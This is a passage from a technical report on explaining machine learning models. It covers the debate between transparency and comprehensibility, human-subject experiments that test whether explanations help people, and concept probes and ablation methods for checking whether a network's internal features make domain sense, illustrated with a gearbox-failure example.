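### Whether comprehensibility requires transparency

Sokol and Vogt argue that transparency is necessary but insufficient for what this report calls comprehensibility. Their own word is "interpretable", which they use in a sense that depends on the observer. A transparent model supplies information, but a person or an algorithm still has to reason about it, often with background knowledge that the model does not contain. They cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which people were asked to name the most important feature in a decision tree from a diagram of it. Although the diagram hid nothing, people tended to choose the feature at the top, which is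 not necessarily the most important one.

The problem with the three-term formula is harder to fix. Training can correct a misreading of a tree, but Sokol and Vogt think that reasoning of any kind helps little with a model built on complex embeddings. The analyst needs information that the formula does not contain.

This supports the claim that transparency is insufficient. The claim that it is necessary conflicts with Doran and colleagues. They require interpretable systems to be transparent, but allow a comprehensible system to be opaque if it emits symbols that a user can reason about. Their examples of comprehensible models include heatmap-like pictures of what activates a network's units and two-dimensional maps of complex data.

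Much of the conflict arises because the sources are concerned with different kinds of understanding. Sokol and Vogt call transparency a prerequisite for understanding how a model operates, in part or as a whole. Doran and colleagues have in mind a user who relates properties of the input to the output. Doran and colleagues are right under this report's definition of comprehensibility, which concerns predictions. The developer needed permission to run the network, but did not need to look inside it, to find out that a lower vibration reading would stop the alarm.

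Sokol and Vogt accept that some explanations are truthful even though a separate procedure generates them. One is the counterfactual, which states what change to the input would alter the output, like the one about gearbox 14. Another is individual conditional expectation, which varies one feature of a single case, holds the rest fixed, and plots the model's response. An engineer could raise the oil temperature input for gearbox 14 from 60 to 100 °C in small steps and see where the estimated risk starts to rise. Sokol and Vogt warn that a counterfactual gives only a partial view and does not apply to other cases, but partial understanding may be all the analyst needs.

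A better argument for necessity is that without access nobody can tell a true explanation from a false one. This holds for explanations of internal steps. If the caption attributes the prediction to the wolf's muzzle, someone has to examine the classifier, or at least experiment on it, to find out whether the muzzle mattered. But rerunning the model on a changed input is enough to check a claim about its behaviour.

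Transparency has a similar role in interpretability. If a vendor encrypted the stroke list, its rules would make as much medical sense as before, but a hospital could no longer confirm that they make sense.

### Whether faithfulness makes the distinction unnecessary

Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, think that Doran and colleagues' distinction is not needed in practice. They assess an explanation by its "interpretability" and its fidelity. Their "interpretability" is close to comprehensibility and requires clarity (a single rationale that stays similar for similar cases) and parsimony (a compact form). Fidelity, their word for faithfulness, requires completeness (enough information to compute the output from the input) and soundness (truth to the model). If a model's workings are inaccessible,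 an explanation may describe them less accurately, which lowers its fidelity. They conclude that fidelity already covers what the distinction between opaque and transparent systems was meant to capture.

This objection is persuasive for the wolf classifier. A fidelity check would show that the caption is false, and a buyer could reject it on that ground alone. Markus and colleagues are also objecting to a distinction based on transparency, and much of what they criticize is absent from a criterion based on the domain. Their argument would defeat the domain-based criterion too only if every faithful explanation described processing that made sense.

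A model can meet one criterion and fail the other. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) recall earlier findings that models for chest radiographs tended to focus on laterality markers, the labels that show which side of the body is which. These markers can be specific to a hospital, so they can indicate where a patient was treated. Suppose a model relies only on these markers, and its explanation reads "pneumonia, because this type of marker is in the corner". The explanation is clear, compact, complete and sound, so it meets all four of Markus and colleagues' conditions. But no radiologist knows of a connection between the marker and an infected lung.

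A stricter kind of faithfulness would not change the result. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, in which the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, in which their intermediate steps also match. Explanatory faithfulness would rule out an explanation that gave the same outputs as the model through different steps, but an accurate description of a model that detects markers would still meet it, because it too compares the explanation only with the model.

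*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) makes the same point about scientific discovery. An explanation approximates a model, and the model approximates a phenomenon. Researchers check the first approximation by comparing the explanation with the model, and the second by comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes. Neither comparison uses information about how the phenomenon works. So without outside evidence, even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model could not show that the model reaches its outputs the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

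Oh and Jin ask whether an account of the world is true, which is more than interpretability requires. The asthma rule for pneumonia patients, for example, used doctors' terms but contradicted their knowledge that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Oh and Jin's reasoning still applies to interpretability, because faithfulness checks don't cover the domain's vocabulary, just as they don't cover the phenomenon's structure.

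Markus and colleagues could answer that a doctor who reads a clear and faithful explanation will notice the marker and reject the model. They list this kind of checking among the reasons for wanting explanations, and cite interviews in which clinicians asked to see which features a model had used. In a hospital with attentive doctors, the two approaches might well lead to the same decision. But the doctor would be judging whether the model's processing makes sense in medicine, which is a judgement about interpretability. The marker model would pass a hospital's purchasing rules if they required only clarity and fidelity.

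### Neurosymbolic models

Some models don't fit in a single cell of the table because their parts belong in different cells. A neurosymbolic model combines a neural network with explicit symbolic reasoning. In a common design, the network turns raw data into symbols such as "pedestrian" or "red light", and rules then derive the output from the symbols. Unlike the reasoning engine that Doran and colleagues proposed, these rules compute the prediction, so a record of the rules that fired shows part of the actual calculation.

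*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes neurosymbolic models as typically interpretable by design if the symbolic reasoning has bounded complexity and the symbols mean the same thing in the network and in the rules. Users can then trace which symbols led to a prediction and correct any that are wrong. But Marra and colleagues caution that the trace is faithful only to the symbolic part and does not explain how the network produced the symbols.

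The gap matters because a model can give correct outputs with the wrong symbols. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop if there is a red light, a pedestrian, or both. If training rewards only the correct decision, it does not penalize the network for reporting a pedestrian as a red light. The trace would then read "red light, therefore stop", which is easy to follow and makes sense as a traffic rule, even though there is no red light in the scene.

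The error becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians. The new rules are correct, but the vehicle would not stop for a pedestrian that the network had reported as a red light. Marra and colleagues call such errors reasoning shortcuts. In a simpler example of theirs, a network is given three images of handwritten digits and trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by reading every image as zero, since 0 + 0 = 0.

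At the level of rules, the driving system appears interpretable, but only as long as "red light" means a red light. We cannot determine from the trace whether the network itself is interpretable. Comprehensibility varies separately from interpretability. A driver could follow a trace with two symbols, but Marra and colleagues note that some symbolic solvers reason over millions of variables. Like the enormous tree, a trace of that size would be too large for any person to follow, even if every symbol had its intended meaning.

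Developers can reduce the risk of shortcuts by training the network on labelled symbols as well as final decisions. In a concept bottleneck model, people label the intermediate concepts, so reporting a pedestrian as a red light counts as an error even when the car stops. This requires a suitable list of concepts and usually many more labels, so it loses one advantage of neurosymbolic training, which often needs labels only for the final output. Adding more rules takes less work and excludes some wrong meanings, but Marra and colleagues warn that it may not exclude all of them.

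## Testing comprehensibility with human readers

Letham and colleagues judged the readability of their list of rules for predicting stroke by its complexity, without asking doctors to apply it to new patients. Many claims of comprehensibility rest on similar estimates. Researchers can test such a claim by giving people an explanation and a task that requires it, then counting how often they succeed.

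### Accuracy after brief study

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, took the idea from schools, where children read a passage and then answer questions about it. In their version, people read a program that a machine has learned. They defined the comprehensibility of a program P for a population S as the mean accuracy with which people from S, after brief study and without further sight of P, classify new cases drawn at random from its domain. For a test with n people,

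C(S, P) = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n,

where each a is the share of cases that one person classifies correctly. Suppose three mechanics study a short list of rules for gearbox failures, hand it back, and then classify 20 gearboxes each. If they get 18, 15 and 12 right, their accuracies are 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60, and C is 0.75. The mean hides the mechanic who got only 12 right, so a plant that has to rely on all three should look at the individual scores too.

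Taking the list away stops the mechanics from looking up each answer. It also makes the test harder than many jobs, where the explanation stays on the screen. Muggleton and colleagues themselves relaxed this condition in one experiment by showing the program again beside the first question.

Muggleton and colleagues also defined inspection time, the mean time people spend studying a program before they apply it. If mechanics reach 0.75 with two lists but need one minute to study one and ten to study the other, the quicker list is better for an analyst with a dozen alarms. Inspection time is easier to measure than accuracy, and they hoped it could serve as a proxy. Among 78 cognitive science students who could read Prolog, a programming language based on logic, slower readers tended to score lower, but the correlation was only −0.38, so time accounted for about 14% of the variation in scores.

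The programs in that experiment defined family relations such as grandparent and ancestor. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother", while others saw the codes q1 and q2. The relation they had to understand was always called p, and they had to suggest a suitable name for it. Students who correctly named the grandparent program averaged 6.56 correct answers out of 7, against 5.04 for those who gave a wrong name. For the ancestor program, whose definition refers to itself, the averages were 5.75 and 3.08.

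Familiar words made the programs easier to understand. It is less clear whether naming a program helped students understand it, because students who could work out a program would also have been better at naming it. When Muggleton and colleagues told some students to think of a name before answering, those students' scores did not improve.

### A rule that students could use but not find

For a second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a fact about invented chemicals. The learning system Metagol found the rules for it from a few examples. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit both the examples and a set of background facts.

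The participants were 43 students with a good knowledge of Prolog. First, 22 of them received only the examples and tried to work out the rule. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and one was right. The group then answered seven questions, read Metagol's rules, and answered seven similar questions. The other 21 students did an unrelated task instead, then read the rules.

| Group | Mean score out of 7 before the rules | Mean score out of 7 after the rules |
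|---|---|---|
| Tried to find the rule first | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| Saw the rules straight away | Not tested | 4.33 |

The averages in the top row leave out the student who found the rule. That student got full marks on both tests, but including that student would raise the averages only to about 2.0 and 5.3.

Practice could explain part of the rise from 1.76 to 5.24, because these students had already spent time on the chemistry and answered similar questions. The second group had no such practice and still averaged 4.33. The difference between 5.24 and 4.33 was not statistically significant, but with 21 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate practice effect.

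The score of 1.76 is also oddly low. Five of the seven questions asked whether the relation held between two given objects, and random guessing would average 2.5 correct answers on those alone. Students probably often answered "don't know" or applied a wrong rule consistently. So the rules may have made some students more willing to answer, as well as better informed.

Muggleton and colleagues presented the result as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning, Michie's grade for programs that can teach people what the programs have learned. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still describes it that way, and proposes testing comprehensibility by checking whether people can use a learned hypothesis correctly. The 2018 result applies to students who could already write logic programs, and a mechanic might find the same rules unreadable.

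### When an explanation makes people worse

A high score after an explanation does not show that the explanation helped. If one gearbox in 20 fails, an analyst who always answers "no failure" is right 95% of the time without reading anything. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, therefore defined the explanatory effect as a difference:

explanatory effect = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

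People in the comparison group study the same training examples but receive no explanation. The effect is positive if the explanation helps and negative if it harms. In the chemistry experiment, the unpractised group scored 0.62 after the rules and the other group scored 0.25 before them, a difference of 0.37.

Ai and colleagues looked for both kinds of effect in a game. They first tried noughts and crosses with university students, German middle school pupils and online workers, and found no consistent effect. The adults already played well, and the explanations seemed to overwhelm the pupils. So the researchers disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories spread over three islands. Each territory carries symbols for one or more resources, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Few people would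 notice that these winning combinations match the lines in noughts and crosses.

A learning program worked out rules for positions that a player could win in one, two or three moves. The rule for winning in two moves is to choose a move that gives you two "pairs" and leaves your opponent with none. A pair is two of the three territories in a winning combination, with the third still free. Participants tried 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then tried rotated or mirrored versions of the original 15. Everyone was told the correct answers during training, but only one group also saw the rules, in words and pictures.

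The main analysis covered 58 online workers whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low, 29 with explanations and 29 without. On two-move positions, the group with explanations did better (p = 0.028). On one-move positions, the explanations made no clear difference. On three-move positions, performance fell after people read the explanation (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation helps only if applying it takes less mental work than solving the problem directly. The one-move rule fails this condition because applying it means looking for a winning move, which players would do anyway.

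An explanation does harm if it is too large to learn. Ai and colleagues measure its size by how many different programs someone could write with the same number of rules, which is

mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n),

where n is the number of rules, m is the number of templates a rule can follow, p is the number of basic concepts, and j is the maximum number of conditions in a rule. In the game, m was 4, p was 2 and j was 2. From people's written descriptions of their strategies, the researchers estimated that the online workers could handle two rules, which gives 1,024 possible programs, and that a group of students could handle four, which gives about a million. The three-move strategy takes seven rules, which gives about 34 billion. Players may have remembered only part of it and played worse with that part than with their own judgement.

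This account is plausible but has hardly been tested. The researchers estimated the limits from the same groups in which they looked for the harm, and the performance analysis included only nine students. They call their results preliminary. Still, the experiment shows how a single average can mislead, because one score for all 15 positions could have hidden that the same set of explanations helped with some positions and hurt with others.

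### Explanations written by language models

In these experiments, the researchers had to adapt the explanations by hand, which is slow and must be redone for each new domain. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate this work with large language models, which are programs trained to produce text. They wanted to teach people to find a single fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible.

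The best test splits the remaining possible faults as evenly as it can. If it leaves a share p of them on one side, the expected information in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Participants scored points according to how much information their chosen test would provide. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them evenly provides 1 bit, while a test that separates one fault from the other seven provides only 0.54 bits, because it will usually rule out just one fault.

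An inductive logic programming system learned the strategy. Two language models trained on computer code then described the learned programs, and another model combined the descriptions into an explanation for lay readers. Three models scored the explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The researchers checked the best-scoring quarter themselves before choosing what to show people. This was sensible, because some high-scoring explanations for one task ignored the structure of the circuit.

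The trial compared 40 people given no explanation, 62 given the language models' explanations, and 42 given short explanations written by experts. All practised on circuits and then solved 15 problems, five each about circuits, water pipes and searching an ordered list. The same strategy works in all three settings, so the water pipe and list problems tested whether people could transfer what they had learned.

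The three groups did not differ significantly in any setting (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41), so neither the experts' explanations nor the automated ones had a detectable effect. In an exploratory analysis, Ai and colleagues looked only at the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. On circuits, those with expert explanations outscored those with none by slightly more than one standard deviation, while the automated explanations again brought no gain. This difference is a good reason to run another trial, but the subgroups were too small to settle whether explanations help.

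The judges had preferred the automated explanations both to those that a single model wrote when prompted directly and to the handmade explanations from earlier studies, including the ones for the Island Game. But the Island Game explanations had improved people's play on two-move positions, so the judges gave lower scores to text that had taught people something. The researchers suspect that the scoring criteria rewarded detail and structure without accounting for the effort of reading the explanations.

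DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models released in early 2025, wrote the text of the final explanations. Newer models may write better lessons, but finding out would require repeating the trial with people.

### How realistic a test has to be

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sort tests of explanations into three levels. They define "interpretability" as the ability to explain something in terms a person can understand, which is close to comprehensibility.

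- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users to work on the real task. Maintenance analysts would schedule repairs with and without the explanations, and the company would compare the numbers of breakdowns and needless stoppages.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. They might read an explanation and an input, and predict what the model will output.
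- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers calculate a proxy, such as the number of rules in a list or the depth of a tree.

The more realistic tests cost more and take longer, since experts' time is expensive and real breakdowns take months to accumulate. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a proxy most appropriate when experiments with people have already supported it. Letham and colleagues' case for the stroke list is functionally grounded, and so are the scores from language models acting as judges. In the circuit study, a high score from these judges did not mean that people learned more.

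Human-grounded tests can reveal problems that counting rules would miss. Muggleton and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Lakkaraju and colleagues compared ordered lists of rules, like the stroke list, with unordered sets. People who read the sets answered questions about the model faster and more accurately, and were three times as accurate when they described its categories in writing.

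The chemistry, island and circuit experiments are all human-grounded. They show that students and online workers can learn some rules from a machine, but they don't show that a maintenance analyst would repair more of the right gearboxes.

### Matching the model and being right

In the chemistry experiment and the Island Game, the learned rules were correct, so anyone who applied them properly gave the right answer. Real models make mistakes, so a test has to separate a person's ability to apply what the model learned from simulatability, the ability to predict the model's output on a new case.

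Suppose the gearbox network classifies 20 gearboxes as "failure" or "no failure" and is right about 18. An analyst studies an explanation of the network and then classifies the same gearboxes without seeing the network's answers. The analyst matches the network on 16 of the 20, so the simulatability score is 80%.

We cannot tell from this how many gearboxes the analyst got right. If the analyst repeated both of the network's errors, 14 of the 16 matches are correct and all four disagreements are wrong, because the network was right on those gearboxes. If the analyst avoided both errors, all 16 matches and two of the four disagreements are correct.

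| | Agrees, network right | Agrees, network wrong | Disagrees, network right | Disagrees, network wrong | Analyst right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst repeats both errors | 14 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 14 of 20 |
| Analyst avoids both errors | 16 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 18 of 20 |

An analyst who repeated one error and avoided the other would be right 16 times. If similar analysts without an explanation get 15 right, the same 80% agreement could mean that the explanation helped analysts get three more gearboxes right or led them to get one fewer right.

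The number of times an analyst agrees with the network measures their understanding of its predictions more directly than the number of correct answers. Correct answers matter more to a plant manager, but they also depend on what the analyst already knew about gearboxes. A test should therefore report both counts. It should also collect the analyst's answers before revealing the network's, because otherwise an analyst who copied the network would appear to understand it perfectly.

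### Simple models and odd apartments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured simulation and accuracy separately. They treat "interpretability" as a hidden property inferred from what users can do, so their results mostly concern comprehensibility. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression.

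The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some had a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used eight. Half of each group saw the model's coefficients and half saw a black box. Another group had no model. On ordinary apartments, every version of the model gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in people's answers had to come from how the model looked.

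For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Suppose a participant guesses that the model will predict $1.2 million, the model predicts $1.0 million, the participant then estimates $0.9 million, and the apartment sold for $0.7 million. The simulation error is $0.2 million, the deviation from the model is $0.1 million, and the error in the participant's own estimate is $0.2 million.

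Showing people the model's coefficients helped only when there were few of them. People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were the best at predicting its output, while people who saw all eight coefficients were worse at this than the other groups.

Better simulation did not lead to better use of the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected people to follow the simple, visible model more closely than the eight-feature black box, but found no significant difference. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

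To test whether people noticed errors, the researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected it less than people with a black box (p = 0.003). The apartment had no true sale price, but participants without a model gave lower estimates. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the coefficients also gave estimates further from the actual price. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, had similar results.

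The later experiments suggest that this happened because people who were busy with the coefficients overlooked the strange layout. In the third, people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and those who could see the model's coefficients then corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that certain apartments were unusual, and for them the disadvantage of visible coefficients almost disappeared.

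These experiments involved lay people and house prices, but a maintenance analyst with a screen full of weights could overlook a loose sensor in the same way. The company could guard against this by asking for the analyst's own assessment first, or by marking unusual readings on the screen.

### What readers add to a clear explanation

Even an accurate and readable explanation can leave people with false beliefs. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people online about explanations of two models that are readable in themselves, a logistic regression and a decision tree. The explanations described the models accurately, so any mistakes came from the readers.

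The study used four kinds of explanation: the model's full structure, a map of which inputs lead to which output, a counterfactual, and a ranking of features by importance. For each kind, participants judged one statement about something the explanation showed and one about something it left open.

A similar test for the gearbox network could use a chart that ranks vibration first in importance and oil temperature second. The statement "The network relies more on vibration than on oil temperature" follows from the chart. For the statement "Hotter oil raises the predicted risk", a careful reader would answer that the chart does not settle the matter, because this kind of ranking does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk.

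For all four kinds of explanation, participants found it easier to recognise what an explanation contained than what it lacked. They understood the importance rankings and maps best, but also drew the most unfounded conclusions from them. Counterfactuals and full model structures were harder to understand but misled fewer people.

Xuan and colleagues tested only four kinds of explanation, so they can't show that clarity itself causes the over-reading. People may draw wrong conclusions from maps and rankings for other reasons, for instance because these seem to summarise the whole model. But the result exposes a weakness in tests in which people only classify new cases. A mechanic could classify every case correctly and still believe that cooling the oil would prevent a breakdown. Testers can find such beliefs by including questions to which the right answer is "you can't tell from the explanation".

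### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they understand an explanation is much easier than testing them. Researchers often use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a questionnaire in which people report, among other things, whether an explanation is understandable and meets their needs.

In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, participants who correctly identified what an explanation said were more confident than those who got it wrong. But on questions about information the explanation left out, participants who misread it were more confident than those who saw its limits. A company that trusted its most confident analysts would therefore be relying on the wrong people for questions about what an explanation leaves out.

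In a related error, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, people believe they understand something much more deeply than they do. The opposite also happens. Xuan and colleagues describe a study by Cheng and colleagues of an algorithm for university admissions. People who could see how the algorithm worked understood it better when tested but did not feel that they did, possibly because there was so much to take in.

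Ratings of a model can be just as hard to interpret. In the first apartment experiment, people rated their confidence in the simple, visible model's predictions 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than their confidence in the eight-feature black box's. But they did not follow the simple model's predictions any more closely, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence when they repeated the experiment.

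Ratings and test results sometimes agree. Muggleton and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Huysmans and colleagues compared ways of presenting a classifier. People answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables than with the alternatives, and they found the tables easiest to use. In another 2011 study, Allahyari and Lavesson asked people only to rank models by how understandable they seemed. Decision trees ranked above rules, but the study didn't test whether people made fewer mistakes with trees.

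People's ratings may also depend on how well they know the domain, a difficulty that Ai and colleagues mention in their 2025 paper. A trainee may rate "rising vibration at the output shaft bearing" as perfectly clear. An experienced mechanic might understand the same phrase better but rate it lower, because they want to know the frequency, the shaft speed and how fast the vibration is rising.

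## Testing whether a model's internal processing makes sense in the domain

Mechanics who classify new gearboxes correctly after reading an explanation have shown that they understood it. Their scores leave open whether the network's own steps make sense in mechanical terms. To test interpretability, a developer has to examine the network's activations and answer three questions:

- Do the activations contain information about a domain concept, such as bearing wear?
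- Does the network use that information in its predictions?
- Do the concepts relate to one another as the domain says they should?

### A probe for bearing wear

A concept probe is a simple classifier that tests whether the information is there. The developer could build one for bearing wear as follows:

1. Mechanics open 400 gearboxes and find worn bearings in 200 of them.
2. The developer runs the network on each gearbox's sensor readings and records the activations in one layer as a list of numbers, v.
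3. Using 300 of the gearboxes, a fitting procedure looks for a concept vector v_c, with one weight for each unit in the layer, and a threshold t_c that together separate worn bearings from sound ones.
4. For a new gearbox, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products. This sum is the inner product ⟨v_c, v⟩, and the probe reports wear if ⟨v_c, v⟩ > t_c.
5. The developer compares the probe's reports with the mechanics' findings on the remaining 100 gearboxes.

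*Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, 2021) gives this inequality as the general form of a concept classifier. For example, a layer with three units might have activations (1.3, 0, 0.4), with a concept vector of (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) and a threshold of 0.9. The inner product is 1.04 + 0 + 0.12 = 1.16, which exceeds the threshold, so the probe detects wear.

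Suppose half of the 100 remaining gearboxes have worn bearings, and the probe is right about 93 of the 100. Guessing would get about 50 right, so 93% is a good result.

The probe has to be simple because a complicated classifier could compute the wear from almost any trace of the vibration data. Even simple probes can be misleading. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which linear probes accurately recovered information from randomised representations of text. The developer should therefore fit the same kind of probe to the raw sensor readings and to an untrained copy of the network. If those probes also reach 93%, training has probably done little to make wear easier to read.

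The vector for a concept may not be unique. Rabold and colleagues found that repeated runs for the same concept gave different vectors, partly because more than one boundary can separate the examples. They trained 15 probes per concept, scaled the vectors to equal length and averaged them. The averaged vector performed as well as those from single runs or slightly better.

### Network Dissection, TCAV and later methods

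Researchers first looked for concepts in individual parts of image networks. In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, Schwalbe (2022) traces much of the field to Network Dissection, a method Bau and colleagues published in 2017 that examines one filter at a time. A filter is a small calculation that the network repeats at every position in an image, so its activations form a coarse map of the image. The method keeps the strongest activations and compares their location with the area that people have labelled as a particular concept, such as a head.

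The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union, the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. If a filter is active on 40 squares of a grid, the head covers 60, and the two overlap on 25, the score is 25 / (40 + 60 − 25) = 0.33. A perfect match scores 1.

A network may spread a concept over many filters, so that no single filter matches it well. Two methods from 2018 allow for this. Net2Vec, by Fong and Vedaldi, learns a weighted combination of filters and uses it to mark where the concept appears in the image. TCAV, by Kim and colleagues, fits a linear classifier to a whole layer's activations and uses the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept vector.

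TCAV also provides partial evidence of whether the network uses a concept. It calculates how fast the output would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction of the concept. For the gearbox network, a positive value would mean that a small step towards "worn bearing" raised the failure score. But the effect of a small change may not predict the effect of a large one. If a bearing is so worn that the failure score has levelled off, a little more wear won't change the score, but removing all signs of wear might cancel the alarm.

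Both methods need people to label examples of each concept. In 2019 Ghorbani and colleagues introduced ACE, which groups similar image patches by their activations and treats each group as a candidate concept. Concept bottleneck models, which date from about the same time, have units trained on labelled concepts.

Researchers who study language models often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers were extracting features this way from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. The features come without names, so a person or another model has to inspect the text that activates each one and suggest a label.

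### Three warnings and forty-one

A probe with 93% accuracy is compatible with a network that makes no use of wear at all. The developer can investigate with an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal part of the model. A common one removes the probe's direction from the activations. If w is the concept vector scaled to length 1, the altered activations are

v′ = v − ⟨w, v⟩w.

With w = (0.8, 0.6) and v = (2, 1), the inner product is 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2w from v leaves (0.24, −0.32), whose inner product with w is zero, so the original probe can no longer get any information from these activations. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

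Suppose the developer takes 100 gearboxes for which the network issued a warning. Removing the "bearing wear" direction changes 3 of the 100 warnings, while removing a random direction changes 2 on average. A second probe identifies which factory a gearbox comes from, and removing its direction changes 41 warnings.

The network appears to have information about wear but to predict failure from which factory a machine is in, which would be a serious finding. One factory may run its machines harder, so that its name is a rough substitute for load. Or it may record its failures more carefully, so that the network has learned differences in record-keeping. A mechanic would reject the second reason and would want the first stated in terms of load.

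Experiments on language models have found similar gaps between what a probe can read and what affects the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder on a model that judges statements true or false, to separate features that mattered to both the probe and the model from features that mattered only to the probe. Removing 16 shared features changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing an equal number of probe-only features changed the answer for 6%, and removing random features changed it for 1%. The probe-only features had the larger effect on the probe's own reading.

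*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a starker split in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. For four concepts, removing features that only the probe used never changed the model's top prediction, while removing features that only the output used always did. The second result is less surprising because the researchers had selected those features for their influence on the output, and in most cases there were more of them than features that only the probe used.

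Probe quality may matter too. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares directions associated with models flipping their answers. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, while removing one that scored 0.778 reduced the flips by 4.8 percentage points. The 0.632 score was statistically significant, so significance alone did not ensure that removing a direction would change behaviour. Three models are too few to establish a cut-off score, and the paper does not propose one.

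### Why removing one direction is not enough

The obvious interpretation of the gearbox result may still be wrong. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) points out that removing a probe's direction usually leaves the information in place. In his smallest example, two activations carry the same value, y. If a probe reads the first, setting that activation to zero disables the probe, but a new probe can read y from the second. The network's output collapses if it uses the first activation and doesn't change if it uses the second. Neither result shows what the network does without y, because the second activation still carries it.

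Jiang tested this on small sequence models trained for tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested or whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones. After he removed a probe's direction, a newly fitted probe recovered the original probe's accuracy. In one model, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after. On the bracket task, removing a single direction reduced one model's accuracy by nearly a third, even though a new probe could still decode the depth perfectly.

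So the gearbox developer should fit a new wear probe to the altered activations. If it scores 93% again, the figure of 3 warnings does not show that the network makes no use of wear, because the network may get information about wear from another direction. The figure of 41 is also uncertain, because the network may be sensitive to the removed direction without using information about the factory. Also, if one factory has older, more worn gearboxes, the "factory" and "wear" vectors may point in similar directions, so removing one would remove part of the other.

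Jiang proposes repeating the removal until no linear probe does better than chance. The developer fits a probe, removes its direction, and then fits another probe to what remains. Suppose this takes 12 directions. The developer then removes all 12 while the network runs and, for comparison, removes 12 random directions, because removing any 12 directions can impair the network.

| Warnings changed by removing 12 wear directions | Warnings changed by removing 12 random directions | Likely conclusion |
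|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 4 of 100 | The network hardly uses wear in any form a linear probe can read |
| 60 of 100 | 4 of 100 | The network depends on wear, or on something closely correlated with it |

The correction can reverse a result. In one of Jiang's models, removing a single direction reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, but removing the full set eliminated almost all of the model's accuracy. Across his two pretrained models, removing the full set reduced relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it by less than 3%.

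Linear probes cannot detect information that the network encodes nonlinearly, as Jiang acknowledges. The procedure also removes anything that predicts wear in the sample, including heat or the factory if they correlate with wear. The developer can reduce this problem by choosing worn and unworn gearboxes with similar temperatures, loads and factories before fitting the probes.

The test would also be worth repeating on gearboxes without a warning. A set of 100 warnings can show only which alarms disappear, and plant operators would want to know about new ones too.

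### How much the known concepts explain

Even if the network does use wear, wear may account for only a small part of its predictions. A completeness test asks how much of the model's behaviour a set of concepts explains. Barez and colleagues describe two scores that help with this. Let M be a measure of performance, such as accuracy:

necessity = 1 − (M without the concepts) / (M of the original model)

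sufficiency = (M with only the concepts) / (M of the original model)

Suppose the network is right about 90% of gearboxes in a test set where half of them fail. The developer has vectors for wear, oil temperature, shaft speed and load. Removing the information about these four lowers accuracy to 54%, so necessity is 1 − 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.40. Replacing everything else with average values gives an accuracy of 72%, so sufficiency is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80.

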